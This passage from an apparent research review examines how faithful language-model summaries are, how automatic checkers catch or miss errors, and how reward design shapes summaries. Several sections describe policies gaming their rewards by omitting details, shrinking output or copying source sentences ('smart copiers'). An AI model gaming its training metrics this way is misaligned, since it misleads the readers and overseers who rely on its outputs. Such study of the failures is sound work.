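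On two benchmarks, the labels correlated better with the average for all five rating models, and on the other two, for three of the five. The clearest result came from HaluEval, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as that benchmark's annotator, so the result may be weak evidence about human judgements.

A manual review provides more direct evidence. On the three other benchmarks, an annotator rechecked 51 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful", and judged 37 of them unfaithful. Summaries with such flags made up 2% and 7% of those labelled "faithful" on two of these benchmarks, and 40% on the third.

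### Human audits of news and books

Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from XSum. Each article had a human-written reference summary and summaries from four models. The annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text, and the researchers counted a summary as unfaithful only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

By this standard, 73% to 79% of the models' summaries were unfaithful, and so were 77% of the references. Most of the errors were extrinsic. The references are the opening sentences of the articles, and journalists often put facts there that don't appear in the rest of the text. Models trained on these references learned to add details too. The models also misrepresented information from the article in 17% to 20% of summaries, compared with 7% for the references.

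In a second round, annotators used the web to check whether the unfaithful summaries were still true. For the best model, all three annotators confirmed only about one in nine as true. The real share may be higher, because a summary was excluded if even one annotator failed to find evidence for it.

Longer sources make an audit much more expensive. Kim, Chang and colleagues avoided paying people to read whole books by recruiting 14 annotators who had recently read new novels for pleasure. The 26 books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training. Five models summarised each book, mostly by summarising sections and merging the results. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the annotators checked each claim against the book and gave reasons. Checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours.

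The table shows the annotators' verdicts as percentages of each model's claims. The last column gives the percentage of summaries that annotators criticised for leaving out important information.

| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify | Summaries with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 52 |
| GPT-4 | 78 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 81 |
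| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 13 | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| Mixtral | 69 | 17 | 11 | 3 | 65 |

GPT-4's claim precision is 78% if partly supported claims count as errors and 94% if they count as supported. Despite these high averages, annotators questioned at least one claim in all but five summaries.

The omission figures come from free-text comments, so they probably miss some gaps that annotators didn't think to mention. Claude 3 Opus also gave too much weight to the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries. The models' ranking partly reflects the set-up, because Claude received up to 180,000 tokens of a book at a time, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral received about 2,000.

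Half of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. One example was the claim that a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business. In the novel, the father bribes people to get the son his dream job. No single sentence contradicts the claim, so a labeller who skimmed the book would probably accept it.

### More recent audits

Ding and colleagues checked 2,044 sentences from several models' summaries of short texts. Two researchers labelled the sentences, with up to three rounds of review. They found 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At a rate of 6%, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence if errors were independent.

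These rates probably overstate how often the models make errors on ordinary texts, because the source texts came from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which selected texts whose summaries caused automatic checkers to disagree. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were borderline, mostly because confirming them required outside knowledge.

The audits published in 2026 are smaller or harder to interpret. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries by three models, rating six aspects of faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 3. The average for factual accuracy was only 2.29, because numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. The average for selective reporting was 2.71, which suggests a milder tendency to present results favourably. Because there was only one annotator, it is unknown how far another expert would agree with these scores.

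*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a much better result for cancer research. In its checks, 89% of facts in model-written scientific summaries were supported, compared with 62% in plain-language summaries by human experts. But the two groups come from different datasets, and the human experts were writing for lay readers, so they may have added background that isn't in the source paper. The study's three human checkers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

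In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts found no distortions in 75 answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about cancer papers. Zero errors in 75 independent answers would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 4%. The models did leave out information, and different models tended to leave out the same things. An answer to a specific question is also easier to check than a summary of a whole paper. For models from spring 2026, the ratings collected by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues remain better evidence. All five models in those ratings scored below the human references on faithfulness.

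### Overgeneralisation in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, audited overgeneralisation specifically. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from ten models, and looked for three changes between a source and its summary:

- A finding about particular patients becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
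- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

"The drug eases symptoms" makes the first two changes. The table shows the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained at least one of these broader conclusions. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% contained one. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

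| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Newer Llama and Claude models did worse than older ones, and ChatGPT-4o did worse than earlier GPT models, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude models didn't overgeneralise, because their regression found no significant difference from the abstracts. But the raw figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is twice that of the abstracts, and its regression result was close to significant (p = 0.064), so the data don't rule out that this model overgeneralises.

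The accuracy prompt made most models worse and improved only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broader conclusion. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as trying not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broader conclusion by 76%.

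They also compared summaries of the 100 medical articles with summaries by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad generalisations. They reported that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalisations, but this figure is an odds ratio (4.85). If, for example, 40% of the experts' summaries contained one, 76% of the models' would, which is about twice as many.

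The coding measures how a conclusion is phrased, which is only a rough guide to whether it misleads. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as an overgeneralisation even if the summary names the right patients. The coding can also understate a serious error. One abstract reported that, among women who had had gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o's summary stated that each healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. The researchers list this as a change of tense, but it also turns a correlation into a causal claim.

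Language models may be poor judges of whether a summary has dropped a qualifier. In the surveys for *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated broad scientific statements higher than laypeople or scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, while people did not. An LLM judge with the same preference could favour a summary that drops the qualifier over one that keeps it.

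### How automatic checkers work

Three kinds of automatic checker are common.

An entailment model reads a source and a claim and estimates whether the source implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For the drug example, the right answer is "neither". *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, a comparison of checkers that need little computing power, places these models among the lighter methods. Many were trained on pairs of single sentences, and *HALT-RAG* (2025) cites earlier work that attributes their failures to the mismatch between such pairs and whole documents.

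A question-answering checker generates questions from the summary and tests whether the source gives the same answers. From "The drug eases symptoms", it might generate the question "What does the drug ease?" The answer in both texts is "symptoms", so the summary passes. The checker can't generate a question about who benefited, because the summary doesn't mention it. Generating questions from the source instead would reveal the omission.

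In tests by Maynez and colleagues, entailment scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.04 for a question-answering method. One summary attributed a coal mine's collapse to "the loss of a coal mine". The question-answering method generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, but the answer was "coal" in both the summary and the source document, so the question didn't reveal the error.

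The third kind is a language model prompted with the source, the claim and a definition of faithfulness. It can apply a definition that mentions scope, but it may still overlook a missing qualifier. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that strong models used this way agree well with people but cost more per check.

### Where the checkers fail

Bao and colleagues tested checkers on 660 summaries written by ten models and labelled by 11 annotators. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfaithful summaries a checker flags and the share of faithful ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%, and the best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, reached only 58%. Low scores were partly inevitable because the researchers had selected summaries on which five popular checkers disagreed, so at least one of the five was wrong about each summary.

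People found these cases hard too, and agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance before they discussed their labels. Better prompting helped the checkers considerably. GPT-4o scored 56% with a plain prompt. On a slightly larger set of summaries, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4o with a method called FaithJudge, and 84% for o3-mini-high.

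Ding and colleagues ran a harder test of the details by labelling individual sentences. The table shows results for some of their checkers with the grey-area sentences removed. Recall is the percentage of unfaithful sentences that a checker flagged, and precision is the percentage of its flags that were right.

| Checker | Kind | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | Prompted model | 72 | 75 | 84 |
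| GPT-5 | Prompted model | 71 | 70 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted model | 21 | 90 | 60 |
| Lynx 70B | Model trained for checking | 39 | 54 | 66 |
| MiniCheck 7B | Model trained for checking | 26 | 55 | 61 |
| InFusE | Retrieval and entailment | 38 | 14 | 47 |

DeepSeek-V3 was usually right when it flagged a sentence but missed almost four in five unfaithful ones. InFusE did slightly worse than guessing. GPT-5 did best, but the test may favour it because the researchers used it and four other models to find possible mistakes in the human labels, and the web pages GPT-5 could search were the ones the annotators had collected as evidence.

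Even GPT-5's errors would distort an audit of a good summariser. Its recall and balanced accuracy imply that it passed 94% of faithful sentences. If it checked 1,000 sentences, of which 60 were unfaithful, it would catch about 43 of the 60 and miss 17, but it would also flag about 56 faithful sentences. More than half of its flags would be wrong, and the estimated error rate would be 10% instead of the true 6%. These mistakes matter more when a developer uses the checker's score as a training reward.

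A checker can still save work by identifying the easy cases so that people can concentrate on the rest. GPT-5 with web pages could classify more than 60% of sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful.

Claims about books are harder still to check. Kim, Chang and colleagues tested checkers on 723 claims about seven novels; 69 of the claims were unfaithful. Their best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its prompt, had an F1 score of 0.58 for detecting unfaithful claims. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect checker scores 1. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.25 when it was given only the five passages that best matched each claim's words. Finding matching passages doesn't help much if the evidence against a claim is spread across the whole plot.

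### Apple's news notifications

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple devices, combined several phone notifications into one short summary. In December 2024, a summary of BBC News alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Other summaries under the BBC's logo said that the darts player Luke Littler had won a final he had not yet played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

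Willison (2024) reported on his blog that the feature also shortened a *New York Times* headline about an international arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". This compression is unfaithful because leaving out "warrant" changes the meaning to an arrest that hadn't happened. A reader who saw only the notification had no reason to doubt it, since it appeared to come from the newspaper.

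The BBC complained in December 2024. In January 2025, Apple promised to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, then suspended them for all news and entertainment apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes. The BBC was reporting on its own complaint, but Apple confirmed the suspension. The coverage lists individual mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the feature was wrong.

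### Why audits can't identify the cause

The Apple case doesn't show whether preference training contributed to the errors. To find out, researchers would need to compare the finished model with the version from just before that training, using the same prompts and sources. Developers rarely release that version. Many open models come with a version trained only on general text, but it hasn't had the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests for summaries, so comparing it with the finished model would mix the effects of that fine-tuning and preference training.

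Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may reward confident, widely applicable answers and so teach models to overgeneralise. As support, they point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. That is weak evidence, because a preview may already have had extensive preference training. Newer models also differ from older ones in size, training data and other ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) goes further, arguing that alignment training causes models to override the document they are given. Its tests include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, which outside researchers can't compare with versions from an earlier training stage.

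Models can produce unfaithful summaries without preference training. The models that Maynez and colleagues audited had learned only by imitation, and nearly three quarters or more of their summaries were unfaithful. Stiennon and colleagues compared a summariser trained on feedback with a supervised baseline, and labellers rated the feedback-trained model as more accurate. But the labellers gave each summary of a short Reddit post a single accuracy score, so the ratings don't show whether the feedback-trained model dropped more qualifiers than the baseline.

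## Training on faithfulness scores

Hosking and colleagues found that people give factual errors little weight in an overall score, so preference labels carry little information about factual accuracy. Some researchers therefore compute the reward from separate scores, including at least one from an automatic fact checker.

Automated checkers give mixed evidence on whether preference training makes summaries less faithful. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) tested three models trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. On AlignScore, an entailment-based checker with a 100-point scale, all three scored 1 to 12 points lower than the same models without that training. On a second checker, two scored lower and the third scored higher. In *Factually Consistent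 Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran an entailment classifier on the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released. About 95% passed, compared with 94% from a supervised model, although the released summaries were a third longer and so had more room for errors.

### Combining the scores

The simplest combined reward is a weighted sum:

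$$R(x,y) = w_F\,F(x,y) + w_K\,K(x,y) - w_L\,\frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $F$ is claim precision and $K$ is coverage, the two scores from a claim-level audit. $|y|$ is the summary's length, $L_{\max}$ is its maximum, and the three $w$'s are weights. *SUMONE* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a model that condenses an AI agent's history. The reward includes a length penalty because the other terms could favour very long summaries that keep most of the history.

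Suppose a source has 10 key facts. One summary makes 3 claims, all supported, and covers 3 key facts, so its precision is 1.0 and its coverage is 0.3. Another makes 8 claims, 7 of them supported, and covers 7 key facts, so its precision is 0.875 and its coverage is 0.7. A reward based only on precision is higher for the first summary, although most readers would probably learn more from the second.

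If precision and coverage are the only weighted terms, the second summary scores higher unless precision has more than 76% of the weight. With equal weights, it leads by about 0.14, but a length penalty can reverse this. If the second summary has 80 words, the first has 30 and the maximum is 100, the first scores higher when the penalty's weight, $w_L$, is above about 0.28. Precision and the length penalty both favour saying less, and only the coverage term favours saying more.

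Another option is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

$$H = \frac{2FK}{F+K}$$

This gives 0.46 for the first summary and 0.78 for the second. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a nearly empty summary gets a low score even if its precision is perfect. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) optimises the "hypervolume" of several scores instead. In the simplest case this is their product, which also falls sharply if one score is low.

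A less obvious drawback of the harmonic mean is that it encourages guessing. Suppose the policy could add one more claim, which would cover a new key fact if the source supports it. The table shows how likely the claim has to be correct before adding it raises the expected reward.

| Reward | Added to the 3-claim summary | Added to the 8-claim summary |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | Never worthwhile | 88% |
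| Plain average of precision and coverage | 71% | 46% |
| Harmonic mean | 23% | 39% |

If every supported claim covers one key fact, then for a summary with $s$ supported claims out of $n$, from a source with $k$ key facts, the harmonic mean of precision and recall is $H = 2s/(n+k)$. Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported makes the expected score $2(s+p)/(n+1+k)$, which is higher than $H$ whenever $p > H/2$. Since $H$ can't exceed 1, the policy gains on average from adding any claim that is more likely right than wrong, and often from adding claims that are probably wrong. This may suit a search engine, but a summary whose readers can't check the source needs a stricter rule.

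### Rewarding entailment

Roit and colleagues used a reward with no coverage or length term. Their classifier, an 11-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that an article implies a summary. The total reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\alpha$ divides the weight between entailment and staying close to the supervised baseline. Only the second term discourages the policy from leaving things out.

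They trained the policy on XSum, whose one-sentence reference summaries are mostly unfaithful. Eleven trained raters then judged summaries of 100 articles, with three raters judging each summary. The raters answered yes-or-no questions about each quality and had to answer no for even a slight fault. The setting with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 also used a higher sampling temperature.

| Measure | Supervised baseline | $\alpha$ = 0.2 | $\alpha$ = 0.1 |
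|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reward's classifier (%) | 64 | 83 | 95 |
| Faithful, according to people (%) | 27 | 39 | 57 |
| Salient, according to people (%) | 62 | 71 | 78 |
| Concise, according to people (%) | 35 | 45 | 61 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of tokens that also appear in the article (%) | 69 | 75 at $\alpha$ = 0.1; 72 at 0.2 | |

With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the share of summaries the classifier labelled faithful rose by 31 points, and the share raters judged faithful rose by 29. The classifier labelled far more summaries faithful than the raters did throughout. Scores from a separate question-answering checker also rose, from 41 to 55 points.

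Part of the gain came from leaving out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the run with an $\alpha$ of 0.2 in which the classifier's verdict changed after training altered the summary. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail such as a time or place, and in 13 it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one. One early summary reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. The classifier accepted a later version that omitted the suspected crime and changed the boy's age to four.

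Raters still found the trained policy's summaries more salient, so the omissions may have been minor. But raters answered a yes-or-no question about one sentence, which doesn't measure how many facts were left out. They may also have been less willing to call a summary salient if it contained made-up information.

Because the reward measured only precision, a policy could raise its score by writing shorter, less informative summaries. The smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, did this, and its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Summaries from larger policies changed only slightly in length. The researchers suggest that a larger baseline model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the KL term penalises them more.

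The reward also can't remove errors that the classifier accepts. Most raters found a fault in 39 of the 100 summaries from the best policy. In 28 of these, the policy had added a small detail, such as a name, number or job title, and the classifier had accepted most of them.

### Scoring three qualities

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, included coverage in the training signal. They took 14,000 documents from seven domains, including news, medical papers and meetings, and had 13 models summarise them. The resulting dataset, FeedSum, has 125,000 document–summary pairs. Llama 3 70B checked each summary sentence by sentence and compared it with a list of key facts, which gave three scores:

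- Faithfulness is the share of sentences without factual errors.
- Completeness is the same as coverage.
- Conciseness is the share of sentences that contain a key fact.

The researchers chose training pairs by the average of the three scores. The preferred summary had to average at least 80%, and the rejected one at least 20 points less. They used 92,000 pairs to train Llama 3 8B with DPO, and trained three more versions on labels from simpler methods. Crowd workers then checked summaries of 70 documents, using key facts that people had verified. The table gives the resulting scores in percent.

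| Labels used in training | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 64 | 78 |
| One overall mark from the 8B model | 87 | 67 | 83 |
| One overall mark from the 70B model | 95 | 68 | 84 |
| Three marks from 1 to 5 from the 70B model | 93 | 66 | 87 |
| Sentence and fact checks by the 70B model | 98 | 70 | 96 |

Replacing one overall score with three left the average at 82%. The improvement came from checking individual sentences and facts. When the 70B model scored summaries from 1 to 5, it rated nearly all those written by language models highly, so 81% of the rejected summaries came from three older, smaller systems. The policy could learn little from such pairs about choosing between two good summaries. With sentence and fact checks, the older systems' share of the rejected summaries fell to 31%.

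The key facts came from each dataset's reference summaries, so weak references still affect the training. References for the how-to articles average seven words and 1.4 key facts. A summary that explains several useful steps may get no credit for most of them, and can score lower on conciseness for including them.

Song and colleagues also trained policies on one score at a time. The automatic scores in this table come from the same model and method that supplied the labels, so the table is a better guide to how the targets affect each other than to true quality. The last column is the average of the other three.

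| Training target | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 63.2 |
| Faithfulness | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| Coverage | 84.6 | 64.0 | 43.8 | 64.1 |
| Conciseness | 87.7 | 49.3 | 89.2 | 75.4 |
| Average of all three | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 73.5 |

Training on conciseness alone gave the highest average score, even though coverage fell by nine points. A developer who chose a policy by its average would pick the one that leaves out the most. The policy trained on all three scores has a higher harmonic mean, 71.1 to 69.9.

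An average can also hide a loss of faithfulness. KTO, a preference method that learns from individual good and bad examples, reached an average of 73.0 with the detailed labels, close to DPO's 73.5. But faithfulness fell from the untrained model's 86.4 to 80.9, and a large gain in conciseness offset this in the average. PPO lowered all three scores. The researchers attribute this to an inaccurate reward model, but they also ran PPO for five times as many steps as DPO, so overoptimisation is another possible cause.

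### Requiring two checkers to agree

Ye and colleagues combined checkers without choosing weights. For each source, the policy writes two very similar summaries, such as the two most probable ones from a search over possible wordings. The pair enters DPO training only if two metrics that need little compute both rate the same summary higher. This rule discarded 27% to 37% of the pairs.

One metric, SummaC, estimates whether sentences in the source imply sentences in the summary. The other, SBERTScore, finds the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence and averages the similarities:

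$$\text{SBERTScore}(y,x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\cos(y_i,\,x_j)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the summary's sentences, $x_j$ are the source's, and $\cos$ measures how close two sentences are in meaning.

Training raised the AlignScore of BART, an older summariser with 406 million parameters, from 61.9 to 86.6 on XSum. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained less, from 86.1 to 88.7. When Ye and colleagues trained the Llama model on similar pairs labelled by SBERTScore alone, its score fell to 85.0, so a second metric helped. Discarding pairs on which the metrics disagreed raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other five.

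AlignScore was not used in the labelling, but it works in much the same way, averaging the best match in the source for each part of the summary. A copied sentence should score well on all three metrics, and none of them rewards coverage. The metrics can therefore agree on a pair for the wrong reason, as reward models with shared errors can, and AlignScore would probably not detect the mistake.

No people judged these summaries. GPT-4o-mini compared them for overall quality with summaries from models trained on human preferences, and chose those from the faithfulness-trained policy only 39% to 43% of the time. The reason it gave was usually the detail in the other summaries. Ye and colleagues consider that detail excessive and think their own summaries are safer without it. They did not measure coverage, so we can't tell how much of the information the policy left out was useful.

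### Matching topics across documents

A summary of several documents can be accurate and still ignore most of them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, addressed this problem with a reward based on topics. A 7B model lists topic phrases for each source and for the summary. With $M_{ij}$ as the similarity between source topic $i$ and summary topic $j$, the two scores are

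$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i M_{ij}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of source and summary topics. The reward is their harmonic mean, averaged over the sources. A length term equals 1 at the target length and falls to 0.37 for a summary twice as long. The researchers divided each reward's weight by its standard deviation, so that the more variable one would not dominate, and then doubled the weight on topics.

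Precision here means relevance. "The drug helped women" and "The drug did not help women" cover practically the same topics, so this reward can't penalise the contradiction.

The policy, a model with half a billion parameters, improved on both topic scores. Training on only one score favoured that score, but the differences were at most about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On related-work sections from scientific papers, training on the harmonic mean gave slightly better coverage than training on coverage alone. The trade-off between precision and coverage was therefore much milder than the one between conciseness and coverage in FeedSum, perhaps because mentioning a topic is easier than stating a fact correctly.

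GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's news summaries to the untrained model's in 74% of comparisons, averaged over both presentation orders. GPT-4.1 and the topic model came from different developers, but GPT-4.1 was judging which summary better matched the sources' topics. Its preference therefore confirms that the policy learned its training target, but not that the summaries were better in other ways. ROUGE, which compares summaries with human references that the reward didn't use, also improved.

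Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries to look for exploitation of the reward. They found none that repeated topic words excessively, so the true rate of such repetition is probably below 1.5%. However, they were looking for only this kind of exploitation and didn't report checking for false statements.

### Whether separate scores help

The four studies differ in how well they could have detected a policy that exploited its reward.

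| Study | Source of the reward or labels | Human judgement of summaries | Coverage | Length | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | Entailment classifier | Yes | Salience only | Reported | Reported |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Yes | Reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Ye and colleagues | SBERTScore and SummaC | No | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Topic phrases and length | Only the search for repeated words | Topics only | Only very long failures | Not reported |

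FeedSum provides the best evidence for separate scores, because people who had no part in the labelling found improvements in all three qualities. The amount of copying hardly changed, with about 69% of the word sequences in the summaries being new, compared with 70% before training. Separate scores also show when one quality improves while another gets worse. A single preference score would have hidden KTO's loss of faithfulness. Detailed labels from a model are also much cheaper than human ones, which cost more than $30,000 for 2,025 summaries in an earlier project that Song and colleagues cite.

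Removing rewards from training can also make summaries less consistent. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a model to update a summary as new text arrives, with separate rewards for keeping enough information, staying consistent and succeeding at a final task. A version trained only to keep enough information contradicted itself or its source in 6.48% of chat summaries, compared with 4.27% for the full method.

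The objection is that every added score is another imperfect target, and the weights determine which one is easiest to exploit. In the earlier example of a dropped qualifier, a lenient checker would pass "The drug eases symptoms" with or without "in women over 50", and the length term would favour the shorter version. Only the coverage score can reward keeping the qualifier, and only if the list of key facts includes the patient group. If the list comes from a reference summary that also left out the patient group, the combined reward favours the misleading version.

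Copying is even harder to discourage, because a copied sentence is always faithful to the source and may also contain a key fact. Li, Xu and colleagues decided against using SummaC after it sometimes scored a prompted model's summaries above the human references. The model had largely repeated the first paragraph of a source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which studies long answers based on retrieved documents, reports that policies exploit faithfulness rewards by copying and that common defences "only move the hack". In the weighted sum above, only the length term penalises a copied passage, and it penalises an original passage of the same length equally.

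## Measuring copying, sameness and tone in the text

A program can measure how many of a summary's words come straight from the source, how much a policy's summaries differ from one another, and how emotional their language is. Nobody has to judge which summary is better, so a judge's biases can't affect the measurements. But they show only that training has changed the text, not whether the change is good or bad. A copied sentence can be the best summary of a post, and a calmer summary may correct one that exaggerated.

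### Counting overlap with the source

The strictest measure of copying is the share of summary sentences that appear word for word in the source. Stiennon and colleagues used a looser measure based on bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. They found the longest series of bigrams that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divided its length by the number of bigrams in the summary.

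Suppose the source reads "The council closed the old bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks" and the summary reads "The council closed the bridge after engineers found cracks". Six of the summary's eight bigrams match, so the overlap is 75%, although the summary copies no whole sentence. The false summary "The council found cracks" still has an overlap of 67%, because two of its three bigrams match.

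### The "smart copiers"

The best-known case of copying comes from the project that preceded the study by Stiennon and colleagues. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. Labellers at the company Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The reward model learned to predict the choice from the scores $r_i$:

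$$P(\text{summary } b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_{i} e^{r_i}}$$

If one summary scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.4, the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first is 43%.

The main policy started from the general pretrained model and was never trained to imitate reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels while PPO was running and retrained the reward model 19 times. After 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. They called such models "smart copiers" because the models varied which sentences they copied.

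The copying policy usually skipped uninformative openings. Its summaries began with the source's first three words for 28% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that open with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". The pretrained model also avoided such openings, so the policy may have learned only the copying from the reward model.

The table compares the copier with the alternatives. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 sources from each dataset. The win rates come from 1,024 sources per dataset, and three labellers voted on each source.

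| Summaries | Accurate out of 30, Reddit | Accurate out of 30, news | Copier's win rate against them, Reddit (%) | Copier's win rate against them, news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 26 | 29 | | |
| Pretrained model | 6 | 6 | 96 | 91 |
| Supervised baseline | 8 | 19 | 97 | 80 |
| Supervised, then trained on preferences | 11 | 20 | 80 | 74 |
| Human references | not checked | not checked | 96 | 84 |
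| First three sentences of the source | not checked | not checked | 45 | 40 |

Labellers overwhelmingly preferred the copier's summaries to the human references, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the copier's summaries, even though extracting those sentences needs no model. The policy that started from the supervised baseline had higher ROUGE scores than the copier on both datasets, yet labellers preferred the copier's summaries at least 74% of the time.

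### Why copying won

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The simpler one is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but didn't mention copying as a fault. For news, they also told labellers to mark down quotations that weren't verbatim. The pretrained model occasionally copied, and training made those summaries more common because they were accurate. The models that paraphrased were often inaccurate, swapping names or merging sentences into false ones.

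Labellers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people, which accuracy alone doesn't explain. The other explanation is that copying is quick to check, so a labeller who mainly looks for copied text can work fast. The researchers had trouble catching this because the labels went into training almost immediately, so the reward model might have learned from a poor labeller's choices before quality checks identified that person.

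The agreement rates support the idea that labellers and researchers had different standards. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four summaries. The paper's main text gives 46% for a researcher and a labeller, but a table in its appendix gives 46% for two labellers and 38% for a researcher and a labeller. The main text's figure for another task also matches the table's figure for two labellers, so both numbers in the main text probably come from the wrong row.

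If labellers had applied the researchers' standard and merely made more slips, their agreement with researchers should lie between the two groups' own rates. Suppose each person finds the best of the four summaries with some fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The agreement between the groups, $c$, then depends on the agreement within each group, $a$ and $b$:

$$c = \frac14 + \sqrt{\left(a-\frac14\right)\left(b-\frac14\right)}$$

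With 61% for researchers (the appendix's figure) and 46% for labellers, slips alone would produce 53%. The observed figure, 38% with a margin of 5 points, is well below that. The labellers seem to have shared some criterion that the researchers didn't. The estimate comes from about 100 sets of summaries, all from the pretrained model, and it can't show that the criterion was copying.

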